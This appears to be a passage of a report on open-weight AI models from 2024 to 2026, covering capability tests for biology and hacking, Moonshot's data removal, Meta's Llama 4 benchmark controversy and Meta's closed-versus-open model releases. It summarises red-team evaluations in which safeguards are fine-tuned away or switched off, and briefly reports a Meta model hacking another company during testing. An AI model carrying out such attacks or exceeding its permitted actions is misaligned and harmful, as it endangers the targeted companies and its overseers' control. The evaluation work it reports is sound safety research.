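The FT's August 2024 column quoted Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute, who argued that the marginal risk was low. He said that people researching a bomb or a bioweapon could get no more from these models than from Google, because the same information was "just being packaged differently". He conceded that open models might do harm in some areas, such as automating online misinformation. The columnist replied that the fears would remain until somebody had studied the added risk and the benefits more thoroughly, and noted that closed AI carries its own risks. The 2026 break-in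 at Hugging Face did involve OpenAI's closed models. Neither this column nor the one from 2023 was an editorial, so their conclusions are the writers' and not the paper's.

Etzioni's comparison works if a model is used like a reference book. But a search engine can't look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, or carry out a break-in. Finding out whether models help with such tasks requires testing, and there were few good tests in 2024.

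### What the tests have found

OpenAI ran one of the most thorough tests of whether releasing weights adds to misuse in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker. Most developers had instead tested whether their models refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a downloaded model because users can remove the safeguards. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled group that had more than a million dollars to spend on computing and could train an existing model further but not build its own. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from three Chinese developers.

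The extra training helped in biology. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four tests of knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, and did worse on the other three. On further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model that could browse the web. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

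The training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, and every version scored below o3. None of the models succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level puzzles. An attacker might be able to make that many tries on their own machines, but would probably be noticed doing so on someone else's.

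OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities that open models already offered.

OpenAI was testing its own product, and its tests used stand-ins for laboratory work, mostly written questions, so they can't show how far a novice would get in a laboratory. But one flaw worked against the company. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so gpt-oss's lead over them was probably smaller than it looked. They also warned that if each release is judged only by its marginal risk, a series of small steps could make open models dangerous, as in the example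 of the ten developers above.

The study left out disinformation, which came first in the FT's list of fears. OpenAI's risk framework tracked biology, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. How much a new model adds to disinformation is harder to judge, since even the models of 2023 wrote fluent text. Propagandists may have more trouble finding an audience than producing text.

The findings on hacking went out of date quickly. By July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as good at hacking as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and longer attacks on simulated networks. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human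 expert about 20 hours. A full run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models and about $46 with GLM-5.2. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers. AISI regards the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on two tests:

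| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for attacking 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws the model used to run any code it liked | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small and poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so a real attack would be harder.

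The closed models were much better than K3, but the institutes had switched off their safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. A closed model may refuse or report a criminal's request, while an open one won't, so GLM-5.2 is the fairer comparison for judging what K3 adds for criminals. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2.

That month, a Semafor columnist wrote that the Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage but could be in the future. *Beyond the binary*, an earlier report from the Centre for Future Generations, noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but said this was no evidence that they were safe.

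### Moonshot trims its next model

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the decision with worries that more autonomous AI could greatly increase cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test instead of 90.5. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33.

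The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. However, the score would otherwise have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. This is probably because hacking draws on general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

OpenAI had been even less successful with biology. It had roughly halved the biological material in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology. Removing data may work better when a developer is more thorough or the knowledge is more specialised, but neither case suggests that it can stop one capability from improving as models otherwise improve.

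Moonshot's figures came from its own launch post. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this part of the post unusually frank, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights were released. Moonshot promised to publish them by 4 November. Once the weights are public, anyone with the right data and enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in. The new model is based on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the largest Llama 2, so few people could do this at home, but a well-funded group could rent the machines.

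Whether the trimmed model is safe to release depends on what it is compared with. It is modestly safer than the version Moonshot could have published, but it scores 48 points higher on the hacking test than Kimi K3, which people could already download. The comparison with Kimi K3 is the one that matters for marginal risk, unless another open model already scored about as high. A higher test score doesn't translate directly into more break-ins, but a 48-point increase is hard to call small.

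Moonshot made this choice voluntarily. As CFG points out, one company can freely publish, with very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. After that, releasing another model of similar strength adds almost no further risk, and a more careful developer has less reason to hold its own model back.

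## Meta's turn to closed models and partial return to open ones, 2025 to 2026

While Chinese developers kept publishing stronger models, Meta became less sure that it should publish its own. The change began with the failure of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. It performed worse than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to exit*, a Financial Times news report from November 2025. Within a year of the release, Meta had replaced the people in charge of its models, lost LeCun and launched a closed model.

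### Llama 4 and its test scores

Meta had announced good results for Llama 4 on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Many outside testers who ran the same tests got different results, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Critics also alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers, which would mean that high scores partly reflected memorization.

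LeCun gave a different explanation in a January 2026 lunch interview with the FT's Heikkilä. He said the "results were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model. One is tuned for conversation and scores 90 on a chat test and 60 on a programming test, while the other scores 70 and 80. If the developer publishes the 90 and the 80 under a single name, both scores are real, but together they are misleading because neither version achieved both. Whichever version a customer picks will score 20 points lower than advertised on one of the two tests.

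Picking the best version for each test also inflates scores through luck. If a developer tries ten equally good versions on a test where chance typically moves a score by 2 points, the best result will on average be about 3 points too high. LeCun didn't say how many versions Meta had tried.

He was also not an ideal source. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company built on a rival approach. But his explanation fits what the outside testers found, and it is more specific than Al-Dahle's.

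The testers could check Meta's figures because Llama 4's weights were public. Meta had argued in 2024 that openness lets outsiders check big companies' claims about their models, and Llama 4 is a good example, though an unwelcome one for Meta.

### Wang arrives and LeCun leaves

LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". In June 2025 Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, a start-up that labels data for training AI models; the FT reported in November that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company. The deal brought in Scale's 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new "superintelligence" team.

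That summer Zuckerberg also said that Meta would be more "careful" about open-sourcing its models, Jiang reported in *Meta changes course on open-source AI* for the South China Morning Post. A year earlier he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". Fortune (2025) compared the two statements but pointed out that he had already allowed for exceptions in 2024, when he said on a podcast that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make opening a model unsafe. Clegg had expressed a similar reservation in 2023. Llama 4 was hardly such a change, so the caution made sense only for models that Meta still hoped to build.

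On 11 November 2025 the FT reported, citing people familiar with the conversations, that LeCun planned to leave and found a start-up. Zuckerberg had decided that Meta had fallen behind and had shifted from the long-term research of LeCun's lab, Fair, to releasing products faster. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Meta had cut about 600 jobs in AI research the month before. LeCun declined to comment but later told Heikkilä that the story "pushed us to accelerate the calendar".

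LeCun told Heikkilä that he left because staying had become politically difficult and because his research had uses, in jet engines for example, that did not interest Meta. He also thought the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning devoted to large language models, which he called "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He complained that the product teams had stuck to ideas that were "essentially safe and proved", and that companies which do this fall behind. He did not give Meta's turn to closed models as a reason, although he had insisted when he joined in 2013 that the new lab publish its research, and said he had also insisted on releasing Llama openly.

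### Who was downloading what

Two weeks after the report on LeCun, the FT covered a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face. OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for ‘open’ AI models* reproduces the opening of the article. Chinese developers' share of downloads of new open models had risen to 17 per cent over the past year, putting China ahead for the first time; American developers such as Google, Meta and OpenAI had 15.8 per cent. Shah (2025) reports in *China surpasses US in open-source AI market, MIT study reveals* that most of the Chinese downloads were of DeepSeek's models and the internet company Alibaba's Qwen models.

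A download count measures how often people or programs fetched a model's files. It is some guide to what developers are trying out, but a poor guide to how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated system may fetch the same file every night. Small models also tend to be downloaded more because more people can run them. The count doesn't include closed models or measure revenue. The lead was only 1.2 percentage points, and about two-thirds of downloads were of models that counted towards neither country.

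Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, more than from any other family. Adapting a model takes more commitment than downloading it, though some of these versions may be little more than copies. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July 2026 companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones.

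Llama had helped to start this competition. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how many Chinese labs first built their models on Llama and its design, then stopped relying on American models. Openness gave others tools that Clegg had said they could never build themselves, and some of them later built better ones.

In December 2025 the FT published *Open source could pop the AI bubble — and soon*, an outside opinion piece by the president of the Mozilla Foundation. It argued that investors had valued AI companies as if only a few could ever build leading models and charge monopoly prices, and that those valuations would fall if open models came close enough in performance at a fraction of the cost. The piece cited research by the economist Frank Nagle, who found that open models were on average six times cheaper to use than equivalent closed ones and narrowed the performance gap within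 months of each closed release. Users who always chose the best model for the price could save $20 billion to $48 billion a year.

The estimate is of what users could save by switching to open models, and many had not switched. Some may have been unaware of the alternatives, but others may value support or object to using a Chinese model, and a comparison of price and test scores does not capture those reasons. The amount is also small compared with spending on AI. A month earlier, the FT had reported that Meta alone could spend more than $100 billion in 2026, over twice the upper estimate. Losing the estimated amount in revenue would hurt the closed developers, but investors are betting on much larger sales later. The argument therefore depends on open models continuing to catch up as the leading closed models improve. According to the piece, closed models would remain useful for cutting-edge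 research.

The Mozilla president also thought the open models from OpenAI and Google often felt "like side projects". Meta's next major language model was closed.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first major model from Wang's team, in April 2026. The Financial Times' *Meta releases first AI model since Zuckerberg’s spending spree* contrasts this "smaller, closed model" with the Llama family. Meta had built the model for its own apps and planned to give selected partners a private preview, and said it hoped to open later versions. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the launch worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

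In a June profile, *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*, the Financial Times looked at how the decision had come about. Several people told the paper that Wang had argued for more emphasis on proprietary, or closed, models. The profile relies heavily on unnamed current and former employees, some of them plainly hostile to Wang, but its account of his view is believable because it matches what Meta had just done.

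According to the same profile, Meta had also built Muse Spark with code and data from Llama 4 and trained it with the help of other developers' open models, including some from Chinese labs, which had themselves learned from Llama. Wang's suggestion that his team had built the model "from scratch" annoyed people who had worked on Llama. Some insiders compared parts of it with DeepSeek's latest model, but the extent of any resemblance was disputed.

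Muse Spark was hard for outsiders to judge because Meta had deployed it mainly in its own products. The testers who had caught the mismatch in Llama 4's scores could not download Muse Spark's weights and run the same checks. Meta's employees could try the model, and several said that colleagues still preferred Anthropic's Claude for programming.

One reason for keeping the model closed is financial. Meta could afford to give Llama away because of its advertising income, but by 2026 it was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, and investors wanted evidence of revenue.

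Safety is another reason to keep a model closed. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer before answering, says that tests without safeguards "could not rule out 'high risk'" in chemistry and biology. The same had been true of Muse Spark itself. Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower once it had added safeguards and offered the model only as a chat service within Meta AI, so its reasoning does not apply to a model that people can download.

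### Zuckerberg argues for openness again

In late July 2026 Zuckerberg gave the FT an interview, published as *Mark Zuckerberg says US should not ban Chinese AI* (Murphy, 2026). Washington was threatening to act against Chinese labs over alleged theft of intellectual property. Zuckerberg said that banning their models would not be "an effective solution" and, according to OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg says US should not ban Chinese AI* (2026), warned of "regulatory capture" by the leading American labs. LeCun had made the same accusation in the FT three years earlier. Zuckerberg had an interest in the matter, because the labs he accused were his rivals and his engineers had used Chinese models.

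He was speaking during a wider dispute, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) traces chronologically. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered signatures for a letter supporting open weights. Meta signed, and so did OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. Three days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build strong open models, but he did not support a blanket ban.

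On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open-weight model in the Muse family. Glimmer has 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning that it trained Glimmer on the larger model's outputs. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta published the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence with none of Llama's limits on who may use the model. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

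Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. He warned that superintelligence controlled by a few people, companies or governments would be worse for everyone else, and he wanted the technology "broadly distributed", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In an interview about the essay, reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others raised. He also wrote that delaying American releases by even a month could significantly increase the risk of losing the lead.

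Platformer, a technology newsletter, observed that the essay's policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Fewer restrictions on training data would help Meta against the writers and artists suing it. Legal protection for distillation would help Meta because it trains models that way, and export controls on chips would hold back its Chinese competitors. The worry about concentrated power may still be justified, but self-interest helps explain why it was less prominent in April, when Meta launched a closed model.

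### The October split

Meta announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) described them as Meta's most capable models and said developers could use Wonder through an online service. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not said at the launch whether it would publish the weights. Three days later, Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept Wonder closed.

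| Model | Launched in 2026 | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed | Meta's own products; private preview for selected partners |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Published | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder | October | Closed | Access through Meta's service |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Published | Meta's own licence, with limits on use and on larger companies |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though still behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He ranked the closed Wonder models much higher, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. That is far better than LeCun had led the FT's readers to expect from Wang's recruits, although it doesn't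 settle whether language models can reach superintelligence.

Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). The security concern resembles Clegg's condition of 2023, that developers should not release extremely powerful systems. It was no longer hypothetical, because a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Performance is harder to understand as a safety reason, and may mean that Meta wants to keep its best product to itself, as its closed rivals do.

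Clegg's condition also differed from Wang's rule in that it depended on what a model could do, while Wang's depends on where a model ranks among Meta's own. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model on the market in August. By mid-October the company had better ones, and it published what Lambert thinks was a version of Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Wonder's existence had not made Spark 1.2 less dangerous. If Meta applied the rule mechanically, it would publish Wonder too, however capable Wonder is, once a stronger model had replaced it.

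Meta can point out that the extra training was meant to make the model resist misuse without outside filters. This should stop casual users, but a skilled group can try to reverse it by fine-tuning, so the relevant evidence would be a test like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. Meta can also argue that releasing the model adds little risk because people could already download stronger Chinese models. Lambert's ranking supports that argument for overall ability, but the argument is weaker for biology or chemistry, where a model may be better or worse than its overall rank.

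Zuckerberg had also promised in August that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. This partly answers the question Clegg left open in 2023 of who would judge when a model had become too capable to publish. How much the board matters depends on the criteria and on whether Meta has to obey an unfavourable review.

The split fits poorly with Zuckerberg's essay. If the main danger is that a few companies hold the most powerful AI, then publishing the second-best model only partly reduces it. Developers who want to use Wonder must still accept terms that Meta can change.

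### An argument about China

In 2023 Clegg presented openness as a remedy for the power of a few large corporations, but by 2026 much of the argument over open weights was about China, whose developers had led the field in open models until October. Lambert wrote that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Wang now expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to be centred in the United States. He also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open.

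By 21 October 2026, US federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek, according to a headline on the site that published Kitson's report. That restriction is much narrower than the ban Zuckerberg had opposed, because it covers only the government's own use.

Running a Chinese model on one's own machines does not require sending data to China, so the risks differ from those of using a Chinese chatbot. The model could still have hidden faults that nobody can find by reading the weights, and users still depend on foreign developers for the next version.

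In the August essay that Nolan quotes, Zuckerberg wrote that the answer to the Chinese models is for American open models to become the best in the world. However, Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than Llama 2's for many mid-sized businesses. Companies can use the model internally, but Lambert reports that a business with revenue of more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy it in products. Llama 2's equivalent clause applied only to companies with more than 700 million monthly users.
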